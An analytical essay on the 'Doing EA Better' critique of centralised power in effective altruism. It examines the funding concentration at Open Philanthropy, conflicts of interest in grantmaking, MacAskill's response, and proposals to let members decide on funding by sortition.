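# The centralisation critique of effective altruism in "Doing EA Better"

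## What the essay argued about power in effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and act on them. Its members give money, choose careers and do research with that aim, mainly on global poverty, farm animal welfare and existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The movement has no official leader or membership roll. In January 2023 about ten of its members, under the name ConcernedEAs, posted *Doing EA Better*, a critique of more than 20,000 words, to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The essay covered topics from reading lists to the use of probability estimates, but much of it concerned centralisation, the degree to which a few people determine what a group does, whether or not they hold formal office. It argued that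 a small, closely connected set of funders and leaders makes EA's important decisions, and that nobody else in the movement can hold them to account.

### The institutions and the FTX collapse

Most of the money came, and still comes, from one source. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* reports that Tuna and Moskovitz have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own, and that they work closely with Open Philanthropy's staff instead. Open Philanthropy announced in November 2025 that it was changing its name to Coefficient Giving. It said then that it had directed more than $4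 billion since 2014 and had moved from working primarily with one philanthropic partner to supporting several (Coefficient Giving 2025).

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded in 2012, runs the main conferences, the EA Forum and a community health team. In 2023 it was legally part of Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one British and one American, that also housed many other EA projects. The Long-Term Future Fund makes mostly small grants to reduce existential risk.

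EA briefly had a second very large donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had taken up EA before he became rich. He ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and used his fortune to finance a grantmaker, the FTX Future Fund. In November 2022 FTX collapsed, and the Future Fund closed with it. The New Yorker's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity* put the losses at eight to ten billion dollars, if not more. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. EA's institutions had taken his money and given him a platform, and journalists had benefited too. Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022), which called for much stronger guardrails in EA, disclosed that his family foundation had awarded a $200,000 grant to Vox's Future Perfect section.

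### Who wrote the essay, and when

"Doing EA Better" says that its authors had written most of the text before FTX collapsed. Some of them had worried about EA's direction since 2017, and the conversations that led to the essay took place in the summer of 2022. The essay treats the collapse as confirmation of their concerns rather than the reason for writing it.

Most of the authors worked on existential risk, and many had a background in the humanities or social sciences. Nobody paid them for the essay. Most held insecure jobs that depended on grants, or lived on savings while they applied for funding, so they had direct experience of what they described and a personal stake in how EA distributes its money. They stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers and their access to EA events and grants. Outsiders cannot check some of their claims, which rest on things they say they witnessed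 but could not document without exposing themselves or others.

### Cremer's earlier criticism

"Doing EA Better" drew openly on Carla Zoe Cremer, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre for research on existential risk. Cremer had first criticised the idea of value-alignment. EA organisations used the term to mean agreement with the movement's outlook when they hired people or made grants, but she could find no clear public definition of it.

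She argues that employers and funders who want the most good for each pound have a reason to prefer people who already agree with them, because they need not debate first principles. Leaders therefore choose like-minded staff and grantees, some of whom become leaders or move to other EA organisations and choose in the same way. EA culture also prizes intelligence, so a newcomer who objects to a leader's decision risks looking as if they have failed to understand it. Small corrections remain welcome and even earn respect, but objecting to basic beliefs becomes risky, and people with such objections go quiet or leave. The movement ends up without the feedback it would need to notice a large mistake, though no one meant any harm. *Doing EA Better* quotes her summary that like-minded groups gain speed at first but that their sameness proves "counter-productive in the long-run".

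Cremer admitted that her evidence was thin. She had her own impressions from 2015 to 2020 and some surveys. In one survey, 81 per cent of EAs favoured consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge acts by their outcomes. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) cites a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers did. That gap does not show that EA's leaders selected for agreement, since a movement devoted to doing the most good will attract consequentialists anyway. John Halstead, an EA researcher who answered the essay at length on the Forum, also defended value-alignment outright. He had worked in organisations that mixed EAs with others, and found that disagreement made everything harder. Cremer had conceded that too much variety can make a group dysfunctional, but neither of them had measured where the right balance lies.

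Cremer next wrote *Democratising Risk* with Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. *Democratising Risk* argued that research on existential risk relied on an unrepresentative set of moral views and needed more democratic methods. In a forum post, Cremer wrote that the paper went through 28 versions and some twenty reviewers before publication, and that a number of people, often senior scholars, tried to stop it, largely because they feared it would offend funders. She did not know whether that fear had any basis. MacAskill, and commenters speaking for Open Philanthropy and EA Funds, replied that they welcomed such criticism or would pay for more of it. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer wrote that disagreeing with EA's core assumptions had become "rather exhausting".

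Cremer took the funders at their word and sent them *EA Structural Reforms*, a list of changes divided into ideas she felt sure about and ideas that needed study first. ConcernedEAs copied her plan for collective funding decisions almost verbatim. They went further than she had on democratising EA institutions, which she had listed among the ideas she was less sure about. They set a three-year deadline for it and did not mark it with the asterisk they used for their own doubtful proposals.

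### The argument in five steps

The case about power stands mainly in two parts of the essay, "Decentralised in theory, centralised in practice" and "Deciding together better", with material on the silencing of critics from an earlier part about pseudonyms. The authors did not number their premises. Put in order, the argument is this:

1. A few people control most of what matters in EA. Open Philanthropy, which Holden Karnofsky and Alexander Berger then led, supplies most of the funding, and many other EA grantmakers get a large share of their money from it. A small team decides who may attend EA Global, the conference where people meet funders and employers. CEA staff, MacAskill and Ord do most of the media work, and a very small number of people, MacAskill above all, sit on the boards of a large share of the main institutions.
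2. These people have close ties to one another. Many are current or former friends, flatmates or partners, and staff move between the organisations that give grants and the organisations that receive them.
3. They do not answer to the movement's members. They decide in private and need not explain themselves, while members can comment on the Forum, usually once the decision is made.
4. This does damage. Grantmakers judge applications from people they know, those who depend on grants keep fundamental criticism to themselves, and mistakes go uncorrected because others hear of them too late.
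5. EA should therefore disperse power and make those who hold it accountable, through more openness, strict rules on conflicts of interest and a share for members in large decisions.

"Doing EA Better" limited its critique in ways that its critics sometimes overlooked. It named people whose careers illustrate the overlap between funders and grantees, but said it was not accusing any of them of malpractice. "Our problem isn't with the leaders, but rather the structures", it said, adding that the authors would need just as much oversight in the same position. It also said that having every EA vote on every decision "would be silly". It applied its criticisms far more to the longtermist side of EA, which gives priority to the long-run future, than to work on poverty or animals. That restriction is consistent with its premises. A charity that distributes bed nets can count deaths from malaria,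 but a funder has almost no way to tell whether a grant has made extinction less likely, so a mistaken judgement at the top can go uncorrected for much longer.

### Why informal power is hard to hold to account

A movement can be centralised without having a leader. The classic explanation comes from the American women's liberation movement, where many groups refused on principle to have officers or rules. Freeman (1972) replied in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* that no group is structureless. People who work together for any length of time develop habits about whom to consult and whose approval counts. If a group has no formal rules, those habits govern it, and only the people who know them can use them.

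Freeman defined an elite as a small group with power over a larger group of which it is part, usually without direct responsibility to the larger group and often without its knowledge or consent. She saw elites as friends who happened to be active in the same politics, not as conspiracies. They talked to each other anyway, and so settled things between them. Such people may behave responsibly, and those who want to keep their influence usually try to, but the larger group never gave them their power and has no procedure for taking it away. She saw the same problem with spokespeople. If a movement doesn't choose its own, journalists choose for it, and the movement cannot dismiss the "stars" they pick. "Doing EA Better" makes a similar complaint about MacAskill and Bankman-Fried as EA's public faces.

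Freeman's analysis fits EA as a whole better than it fits the organisations inside it, because Open Philanthropy and CEA have chief executives and boards, while the movement has no constitution. Money is a larger difference between EA and the groups Freeman described. She wanted the group to select the people in authority and keep the final say over what they did, which is possible when their authority depends on the group's cooperation. Moskovitz and Tuna's influence depends on their own fortune, which they can take elsewhere. Freeman did notice a small version of this problem, in which a member whose husband owned the printing press could sway how the group used it. Her remedy was equal access to such resources, which she admitted was not always perfectly possible.

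### What depends on what

"Doing EA Better" makes separate factual claims that a few people control the money, that they are close to one another, and that they answer to no members. Either of the first two could be true without the other, since three funders could control nearly all of EA's money without ever having met. The lack of accountability is unsurprising in Open Philanthropy's case, because any private foundation answers to its donors, its trustees and the law, and not to the people who apply for its grants. The criticism has more force against CEA and prominent individuals, who act or speak in the name of a movement that did not choose them.

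The causal claims need more support, and each of the three harms has a different source. Conflicts of interest come from personal ties. Requiring grantmakers to stand aside when a friend applies could remove most of these conflicts without making funding any less concentrated. Breaking up a large funder would do little to reduce them if the new funders' staff still shared houses.

Dependence on a few funders silences critics even if no funder ever punishes anyone. An applicant who believes that grantmakers know each other, and that one bad impression may lose her every future grant, has good reason to drop a critical project even if she thinks retaliation unlikely. Promises of tolerance do little to change that reasoning, and ConcernedEAs said they would remain anonymous until they saw signals that involved more sacrifice. Halstead doubted this account. He had co-written a critique arguing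 that most of the money EA had spent had been highly suboptimal, and he had been rewarded for it. He asked who had suffered apart from Cremer and Kemp. ConcernedEAs replied that Halstead was a well-known researcher with orthodox views, and that if people are afraid to publish, there will be few publications to cite. The reply is logically sound, but it means that a shortage of examples cannot count for or against their claim. An anonymous survey of grantees would be better evidence than either side's anecdotes.

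The claim about uncorrected errors depends on secrecy and on a theory of how groups think. If members learn of a decision only after leaders have made it, they can complain but cannot prevent it. "Doing EA Better" also argued, from research on collective intelligence, that diverse and egalitarian groups reach better judgements than hierarchical ones. Halstead cited work suggesting that the intelligence of individual members matters more. In their reply, the authors conceded that the literature is mixed and that they had overstated the benefits of diversity "along essentially all dimensions". The weaker claim, that secrecy delays correction, is therefore much better supported than the claim that a broader group would have decided more wisely.

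The conclusion also does not follow from the harms alone. Someone could accept every one of them and still prefer expert grantmakers who publish their reasons and declare their friendships, or deny that any harm has occurred and still think that people who devote their careers to a movement deserve a say in it. "Doing EA Better" also gives a moral reason, that ending poverty or preventing extinction concerns billions of people. But this is a reason to consult those billions, and EA's members do not represent them well. The essay itself describes members as overwhelmingly white, male, upper-middle-class and from a narrow range of academic backgrounds. Cremer and Kemp borrow a definition of an elite as a group with decision-making powers whose members a random draw from the population would be unlikely to select. An assembly of EAs would also meet that definition. The case for giving power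 to the membership in particular has to rest on what members know and contribute.

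## Grants, boards and private deals: testing the evidence

ConcernedEAs supported their account of power with a handful of cases: grants to organisations with ties to the funder's staff, grants to grantmakers' friends, a possible bid for Twitter, and the trouble Cremer and Kemp had publishing *Democratising Risk*. Most of the facts hold up, but several of the cases prove less than ConcernedEAs thought.

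### Open Philanthropy, MIRI and CSET

*Doing EA Better* gives Luke Muehlhauser as an example of people moving between funders and grantees. He ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical research on the dangers of advanced AI. In May 2015 he announced in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* that he was leaving for a research job at GiveWell, then still a partner in Open Philanthropy. In MIRI's *June 2015 Newsletter*, he promised to keep supporting MIRI "both financially and as a close advisor". *Doing EA Better* does not mention this promise, though it is better evidence of a continuing tie than the job change.

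Open Philanthropy gave MIRI its first $500,000 in 2016, and from the record the grant does not look like a favour to a colleague's old employer. Open Philanthropy named Nick Beckstead as the main investigator and attributed the judgements mostly to him, Daniel Dewey and Holden Karnofsky. It did not list Muehlhauser, though it did not say whether anyone had consulted him. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. Technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed its recent work, and all but one of the papers failed to impress them. The advisers thought the total output comparable to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and published its "strong reservations".

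It gave the smaller sum partly because it doubted its own assessment and partly because MIRI had worked on the problem when almost nobody else did. It also favoured MIRI because the organisation seemed "particularly well-aligned with our values". Cremer had argued that EA funders select for agreement, and here a funder acknowledged in print that it had done so, although agreement was one reason among many.

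The later grants are harder to judge. In 2016 Open Philanthropy expected to stop funding MIRI within two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), it then gave $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the earlier yearly amount. The main reason was a very positive review from one respected machine-learning researcher, though Open Philanthropy remained sceptical given the balance of its advisers' opinions. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records another $2,652,500. A committee set the amount, and Open Philanthropy's view of the pros and cons had changed little. A 2020 grant of $7,703,750 and $150,000 for a retraining programme bring the total to $14,756,250, so ConcernedEAs' figure of over $14 million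 is right. One enthusiastic review is weak grounds for such an increase, but nothing in these records attributes the increase to Muehlhauser.

ConcernedEAs' other example was Helen Toner, who went from Open Philanthropy to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The founding grant was $55 million over five years, according to Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Muehlhauser, who later led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, investigated that grant and another, which Open Philanthropy put at $38.92 million. The two total almost $94 million, and there was another grant in January 2021, so "close to $100 million" is fair. Open Philanthropy described Toner's career openly when it announced the founding grant. She had been a senior research analyst there, then lived in Beijing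 as an affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, and then became CSET's director of strategy.

Both careers fit the description of a revolving door, but neither shows that money went to the wrong place. Few people worked on AI risk in 2015, so a funder that wanted staff with knowledge of the subject would have had to hire from organisations it might later support. Establishing favouritism would require comparing applicants who knew the grantmakers with applicants who had equally good proposals but no such ties. That comparison needs the rejected applications, which only the funders hold. ConcernedEAs asked for independent evaluations of how well grantmakers predict a project's success, which would at least show whether people are right to trust their judgement.

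### Housemates and shared boards

The conflict of interest was plainer at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). In August 2019 its grantmakers disclosed that several grants had gone to their housemates and personal friends. According to ConcernedEAs, the fund promised stricter rules in later posts but then appeared to stop publishing conflict-of-interest statements, with one exception.

That silence could mean that the grantmakers began to recuse themselves when a friend applied, which left less to disclose, or that they went on as before without telling anyone. Donors cannot tell which from published grants alone. The episode also gave other grantmakers a reason to say less, since critics knew about the friendships only because the fund had disclosed them.

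A Forum user posting as Ludwig complained in *Bad Omens in current EA Governance* (2022) that the board of Effective Ventures (EV) had authority over CEA, EA Funds, the careers service 80,000 Hours and the pledge organisation Giving What We Can, among other projects that EV housed. In July 2021 the LTFF, part of EA Funds, had granted $177,000 to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was then also an EV project, so EV was legally paying itself.

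Ludwig made some errors and corrected them. Giving What We Can had disclosed its ties to the funds it recommended, though not on the page where Ludwig looked. Ludwig also withdrew the suggestion that EV's founders had designed it for central control, and accepted that the projects had joined to share administration and oversight. Staff of Giving What We Can said they set their own strategy and raised their own money, and that leaving EV could set back their growth by one or two years.

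Commenters also pointed out that Claire Zabel, a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy, sat on EV's board while Open Philanthropy funded CEA. Funders often take seats on the boards of charities they support, and a good grantmaker may well improve the organisation. But although the seat lets the funder supervise the charity, it adds no outside oversight of the funder.

### MacAskill's messages to Elon Musk

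ConcernedEAs called William MacAskill's attempt to connect Sam Bankman-Fried with Elon Musk the "flashpoint" of centralisation in EA. MacAskill's messages with Musk became public in September 2022 as exhibits in Twitter's lawsuit against Musk. That March, MacAskill had told Musk that Bankman-Fried had for some time been interested in buying Twitter and improving it, and had offered to put them in touch. When Musk asked whether Bankman-Fried had huge amounts of money, MacAskill passed on Bankman-Fried's own estimates that $1 billion to $3 billion would be easy and that up to $15 billion might be possible with outside financing. Musk then asked whether MacAskill vouched for him, and MacAskill said that he very much did. Bankman-Fried and Musk did not end up buying Twitter together.

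ConcernedEAs wrote that MacAskill and Bankman-Fried had seemingly made the decision alone, and that it could have been the most consequential one ever taken in EA's name. This goes too far, because the messages record an introduction, and any decision to invest would have been Bankman-Fried's. He needed nobody's permission to spend what people then believed was his own fortune, and his promise to give it away did not make it common property. ConcernedEAs also assumed that the money would have been lost to other EA projects, but an owner can later sell a stake in a company.

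The criticism of MacAskill's role is stronger. He was EA's best-known advocate, and he vouched for its richest donor to one of the richest men in the world. If the deal had gone ahead and turned out badly, thousands of people in EA who had never heard of it would have shared the damage to the movement's reputation. The case is therefore better evidence about spokesmen whom the movement didn't choose than about who controls its money.

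### Were critics silenced?

ConcernedEAs' main evidence for their claim that EA punishes deep critique was the reception of *Democratising Risk*. By deep critique they meant criticism of core beliefs, basic practices or powerful people. Cremer and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, and according to ConcernedEAs it caused conflict at Kemp's research centre for much of 2021. The scholars who tried to stop the paper were afraid of funders, but Cremer did not report a threat from any funder.

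She did report that the more strongly reviewers identified with EA, the worse they reacted. This is suggestive, but she and Kemp had picked about half of the reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical. Some readers also thought the paper was poor. One commenter complained that it supported its case against the dominant approach with a citation or two instead of an argument, and held that a researcher who keeps making bad arguments should eventually lose funding. The same commenter admitted that people inside a school of thought find it hard to tell bad criticism from unwelcome criticism. A funder could therefore reject every deep critique as poor work, in good faith, and leave the critics no better off than if it had rejected them for being unwelcome.

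John Halstead was doubtful because hardly anyone besides Cremer and Kemp seemed to have suffered. ConcernedEAs replied that suppressed work leaves few examples, but they offered some. They pointed to their own anonymity, and to people who said in the comments that they had kept quiet for fear of losing EA funding or access to EA spaces. They also described a pseudonymous entry to a 2022 contest for criticism of EA. Its author warned about the risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried, and it won nothing. Forum users heavily downvoted a related comment that gave reasons to be wary of him, and the commenter eventually deleted it.

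This is the most uncomfortable of the examples because FTX collapsed a few months later, but it is still weak evidence of punishment by funders. Most entries to any contest lose, and ordinary readers cast the downvotes. Together, the examples document fear very well, but none shows an EA funder cutting someone off for criticism. Halstead was right to press this point, since only actual retaliation would show that the fear was accurate.

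### MacAskill's account of who decides

The fullest insider description of EA's power structure is MacAskill's *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA* (June 2023). He estimated that Open Philanthropy supplied about 70 per cent of the money for EA movement-building (conferences, student groups, careers advice and similar work). He based this on known funding from 2012 to 2023, leaving out the FTX Future Fund, which no longer existed. The figure is therefore a share of the whole period's funding, not of one year's, and it excludes EA's spending on malaria and farm animals. He added that a movement-building project costing $1 million a year or more would probably need Open Philanthropy's support.

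EV housed most of this work. MacAskill also named 17 "senior figures", including himself, and said the list was incomplete. All 17 had held positions at Open Philanthropy or senior positions at EV. About 30 senior or core people usually met once a year at an event formerly called the Leaders' Forum.

MacAskill denied that anyone ran EA. No person or organisation saw itself as responsible for all of it, and CEA had said that it did not want control over the community. People could start rival projects, and Open Philanthropy had funded some of them, including one that competed with CEA's work with student groups. He called EA a "do-ocracy", in which things happen because somebody decides to do them. When something went wrong, often nobody had been formally responsible for preventing it.

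He divided centralisation into five dimensions and rated EA on each:

| Dimension | What it measures | MacAskill's rating in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making power | How far a small group determines what the whole does | In the middle |
| Ownership | Whether anyone legally owns the name or ideas | Very decentralised |
| Group membership | How hard it is to join or leave, and who controls this | Fairly decentralised |
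| Information flow | Whether information only moves down from decision-makers, or also up and sideways | Fairly decentralised |
| Culture | Whether people act on their own judgement or defer to high-status members | In the middle |

The rating for ownership depends on whether "effective altruism" is trademarked, which is disputed. MacAskill wrote that there was no trademark, while the Forum post *In what sense does EA have something like a leadership?* claimed that CEA owned one and sometimes used it to pressure other projects. Its author had only scattered anecdotes about the pressure. The post is more useful on how different kinds of power combine. CEA could set up EA Funds because people trusted it, and EA Funds then gave it influence over money as well.

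MacAskill saw advantages in more centralisation. Some problems affect everyone in EA, such as members who harm others, or the choice of whether to associate with a very public new donor, much like the one he had faced with Bankman-Fried. A central body could also stop bad projects and avoid duplicated work. Charities have no prices to signal which services people need most, so the usual economic case for competition applies less well to them. It is also easier for a movement to decentralise than to centralise, so staying centralised keeps both options open.

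Against this, he argued that people in different countries and fields know their own circumstances best, and that competition improves services even without prices. A movement that depends on one organisation can also collapse if that organisation does. He worried in particular that EA might become stuck with its founders' beliefs, because people who disagree leave. He gave most weight to a practical point, that nobody can expel a person from EA or stop them from using its name, so a central authority would have few ways to enforce its plans. With much uncertainty, he favoured decentralising, and thought EA should resemble an academic field such as analytic philosophy, in which various groups offer journals, conferences and job boards and none is in charge.

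Several commenters thought that his facts contradicted his ratings. One rated EA about eight out of ten for centralisation, because one organisation supplied 70 per cent of the money, another ran the central institutions, and all the senior figures came from those two, in a movement of perhaps 10,000 people. The same commenter used the comparison with philosophy against him, arguing that philosophers would surely call their field centralised if the American Philosophical Association controlled 70 per cent of philosophy grants and unelected officials ran the journals and conferences.

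A defender replied that people other than funders also make decisions. EA organisations write their own strategies, and most of the more than 650 people who organise local groups have probably never met the senior figures. The defender added that Open Philanthropy does not threaten to withdraw money to get its way. Another commenter answered that power does not require micromanagement. They preferred to judge power by how likely someone is to succeed if they want to change something important, and by that test they thought Open Philanthropy had a great deal. The co-director of the Dutch EA organisation gave an example of influence without orders. Most national groups got nearly all their money from CEA, which got nearly all of its money from Open Philanthropy's programme for longtermist community growth. This gave the groups an incentive to promote longtermism, whether or not their members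 wanted that.

The critics make a stronger case than MacAskill about decision-making power. He showed that nobody in EA gives orders to everyone else, but a funder that most large projects need has something close to a veto over which of them exist. His account is more convincing for small projects, which need little money, and for membership, which nobody controls.

### What has changed since 2023

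The legal structure has decentralised the most. MacAskill expected about half of EV's projects to leave within a year or two, and he planned to resign from the board of its British charity after 11 years. EV went further in December 2023, when it announced that it would spin out all its projects and then wind down. CEA has since become independent. The break-up ends the arrangement that Ludwig objected to, in which one board oversaw both a fund and its grantees. A seat on EV's board also no longer brings authority over much of the movement.

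In 2025 CEA and EA Funds announced a merger, reversing an earlier separation that MacAskill thought had gone well. The merger puts the LTFF in the same organisation that runs the EA Forum and decides who attends EA Global. This gives applicants who worry about offending one part of EA's leadership more reason to worry, even if staff keep grants and admissions strictly apart.

A project that left EV also gained legal independence and its own board, but not a new funder. MacAskill's figure of 70 per cent covers the years up to 2023, so it does not show how the main funder's share has changed since. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has moved to working with several donors, which makes EA less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune. But if new donors give through the same grantmaking staff, applicants still have to persuade the same people. MacAskill had also suggested regranting,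 in which a funder gives other people budgets to hand out. This would spread the decisions as well as the money.

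## The proposal to let the community decide how money is spent

Regranting leaves a donor free to choose who gets a budget. ConcernedEAs wanted EA's members to make the decisions themselves. The list of reforms at the end of *Doing EA Better* is long, and many items have deadlines, which the authors called rough estimates. These are the main ones about money and power:

| Proposal | Deadline, from January 2023 |
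|---|---|
| EA institutions publish their funding sources and explain how they make decisions | 6 months |
| Members get a democratic way to change institutions' constitutions | 12 months |
| Large funders, such as Open Philanthropy and EA Funds, split into smaller independent bodies | 3 years |
| Institutions halve their reliance on EA funders and technology billionaires | 5 years |
| Members make funding decisions collectively | 5 years |
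| Members elect leaders regularly and can recall them | None |
| Grantmakers report conflicts of interest in detail | None |

ConcernedEAs also wanted donors to commit much of their wealth to trusts controlled by EA bodies. The rest of the plan depends on this commitment more than they acknowledged, because without it a donor who dislikes the result of a vote can stop giving.

"Doing EA Better" proposed starting collective funding with small pots of money in a "safe" cause area, each allocated by a different method. The authors did not define "safe", but global health would probably qualify, since a bad grant there usually wastes money and does no further harm. Meanwhile, random samples of members would review the decisions of one existing grant committee. Every method would include a public discussion followed by a vote, and subject experts would always take part. The authors were less sure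 about giving out some of the money by lottery after removing the worst applications.

### A panel on a small fund, step by step

Among other methods, "Doing EA Better" favoured sortition, the choice of decision-makers by random sample, as in a citizens' jury. The paper gave only an outline, so the figures and some details in the following example are invented. Suppose a global health fund has $500,000 to give away and EA has 4,000 eligible members.

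1. The organisers invite a random sample of members and pick 20 of those who accept, so that the panel roughly matches the membership in country, occupation and preferred cause.
2. Staff remove hopeless applications. Specialists publish an assessment of each remaining one, including the case against it.
3. Panellists declare their ties to applicants and stand aside where they have any.
4. The panel questions the specialists and applicants, discusses the proposals over several weekends and publishes the main arguments.
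5. The panel votes. It could use simple majorities or quadratic voting, in which *n* votes for a project cost *n*² credits. A panellist with 100 credits could cast ten votes for one project, or five votes for each of four.
6. The fund pays for the highest-ranked projects until the money runs out.
7. An ordinary grant committee ranks the same applications separately. Some years later, evaluators who don't know which group chose which projects compare the results.

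If each panel member spent five days on the work and received $300 a day, their time alone would cost $30,000, or 6 per cent of the fund. The comparison in the last step could take many rounds to produce a useful result, because only the projects on which the panel and the committee disagreed would count.

The outline doesn't specify how much power the experts would have. ConcernedEAs said only that the process should weigh them "appropriately". If experts could only advise, the panel could fund something that every specialist thinks is useless. If they had a veto, the panel would start to resemble the committee it was meant to replace.

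### The evidence on group decisions

The authors expected panels to make better decisions as well as fairer ones. Whether panels would do so depends partly on how much a group's diversity matters compared with its members' intelligence. The authors and Halstead disagree about this, and there are good studies on both sides.

Anita Woolley and colleagues published the best-known study of collective intelligence in *Science* in 2010. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave them puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor accounted for more than 40 per cent of the variation in performance. The members' average intelligence predicted this factor only weakly. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and if everyone spoke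 about equally often. Groups with more women also did better, largely because women scored higher on the emotion test.

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested these findings in 2017, in three studies with 312 people, but found that individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Neither equal speaking nor the number of women helped. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others pooled 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how well a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skill did. The larger body of data therefore supports Woolley, though her own team assembled it.

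Even so, this research provides little evidence about whether a random panel would make better grants. Laboratory tasks take minutes and researchers can score them immediately, while grantmakers must predict what a project will achieve over years. The studies also did not test diversity of academic discipline and political outlook, the kinds ConcernedEAs most wanted. And because a grant committee is also a small group, if equal discussion improves judgement, Open Philanthropy could have its junior staff speak first without giving up any power.

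ConcernedEAs pointed to Ireland and Mongolia as examples of deliberation by random samples. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had 99 members of the public and a judge as chair. It spent five weekends on abortion, and 64 per cent of the members who voted supported making abortion lawful without restriction as to reasons. In the 2018 referendum, 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. In a 2019 experiment, James Fishkin, Larry Diamond and colleagues brought 523 American voters together for a long weekend of discussion and compared them with a control group of 844 who stayed at home. The participants' views on the most divisive issues moved closer together.

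These cases show that ordinary people can study a hard subject, change their minds and reach a result that others accept, but not that the result was correct. For abortion, it is unclear how anyone could test that. Assemblies are therefore better suited to choices that are largely about values, such as how much to spend on chickens and how much on children, than to questions of fact, such as which of two laboratories is more likely to produce a useful vaccine. Specialists have more authority than others only on the questions of fact. ConcernedEAs seem to have partly recognised this, since they recommended assemblies for major strategy and "big-picture funding-allocation questions", but their five-year goal covered funding decisions in general.

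### Who counts as a member

Halstead's main objection was that nobody can say who belongs to EA. He wrote in the comments on *Doing EA Better* that if EAs controlled Open Philanthropy's spending, they would control about $10 billion. He argued that people with no interest in EA would then want a vote, and that it would be undemocratic to refuse them. He expected spending on engineered pandemics, AI and farm animals to fall almost to zero.

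The authors replied that they had never proposed giving a vote to anyone who asked. Members could qualify by showing commitment in some demanding way, such as keeping a giving pledge for some years, working at an EA organisation, organising a local group or taking an active part in EA Global. They argued that hardly anyone would spend years pretending to be an EA for a small chance of a seat on a panel, especially if that panel controlled only part of one fund.

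Random selection does reduce impostors' influence. In the example above, 100 impostors among the 4,000 members would get an average of half a seat on a panel of 20. In an open vote, they would cast about a fifth of the votes if all of them voted and only one in ten genuine members did. But random selection works only if genuine members agree to serve. If nine in ten of them decline and no impostors do, the impostors would get about a fifth of the seats.

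A worse problem is that the suggested qualifications would produce an electorate made up largely of people whom existing leaders had already approved. A small team decides who attends EA Global, which "Doing EA Better" itself criticises, and EA employers and funders largely decide who works at EA organisations. Looser rules would let in more dissenters, but also more impostors.

Dustin Moskovitz seriously considered Cremer's version of the plan but rejected it, mainly because of the membership problem, as he explained in the comments on Nick Whitaker's *The EA community does not own its donors' money* (2023). He had asked Justin Rosenstein, his co-founder at the software company Asana, who had since started a group that favoured sortition. Rosenstein thought it was effectively impossible to define a good electorate unless it was everyone in a place or everyone in the world. Moskovitz added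 that even organisations whose members pay fees are vulnerable, and said that outsiders had nearly taken over the Sierra Club, an environmental group, in San Francisco in 2015.

Other commenters suggested weighting votes by karma, the points that Forum users earn when others upvote them. One of them argued that if each point directed $10, a bright student who cared only about climate change might help that cause most by pretending to be an effective altruist and earning 40 to 60 points an hour.

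Halstead was not satisfied with the authors' reply either. Restricting the vote made the plan safer, but it left a narrow group in charge, and he asked why they didn't give the money to the United Nations if democracy was the aim. He suggested a fair test, in which one of the EA Funds would be run democratically and donors could decide whether to support it, though he said he would not support it himself.

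### Donors' money and workers' sacrifices

Whitaker objected that the money belonged to Moskovitz and Tuna, who were interested in EA's advice but not obliged to follow it. If they refused to hand over control, EA organisations could jointly turn down their grants, but tens or perhaps hundreds of people would have to risk their livelihoods, and the threat would put off new donors. He also thought that Karnofsky and Berger made better funding decisions than almost any other EA, and certainly better than a random sample of EAs would. He was more open to changing EA Funds, which he regarded as a community project rather than a private foundation.

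A commenter at Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation that builds tools and spaces for the community, replied that many EAs could have become rich but chose research or charity work because they trusted others to earn the money. If a donor backs out of that arrangement, which they can do at any time, a researcher cannot recover ten years of lost earnings. The commenter concluded that the workers have a claim on some of the funds. Lightcone's pay policy reflects this view, offering staff what they could earn in industry minus 30 per cent.

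Another commenter asked when anyone had agreed to such a deal. People who moved into direct work could expect funding if their work was good, but so could someone who had never heard of EA. A third commenter noted that EAs had helped set up Bankman-Fried's trading firm, while Moskovitz made his fortune without them. The argument from sacrifice is therefore weak against Moskovitz, the donor who matters most. It also would not support giving each member one vote, as the Lightcone commenter said, who preferred to give people control in proportion to their past impact.

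A more practical suggestion was to let members vote on grants that fell just above or just below Open Philanthropy's bar. Open Philanthropy would lose little by its own estimate, since it was already nearly indifferent about those grants, and it would learn whether members noticed things its staff had missed. But members would have no say in the large strategic choices that ConcernedEAs cared about most.

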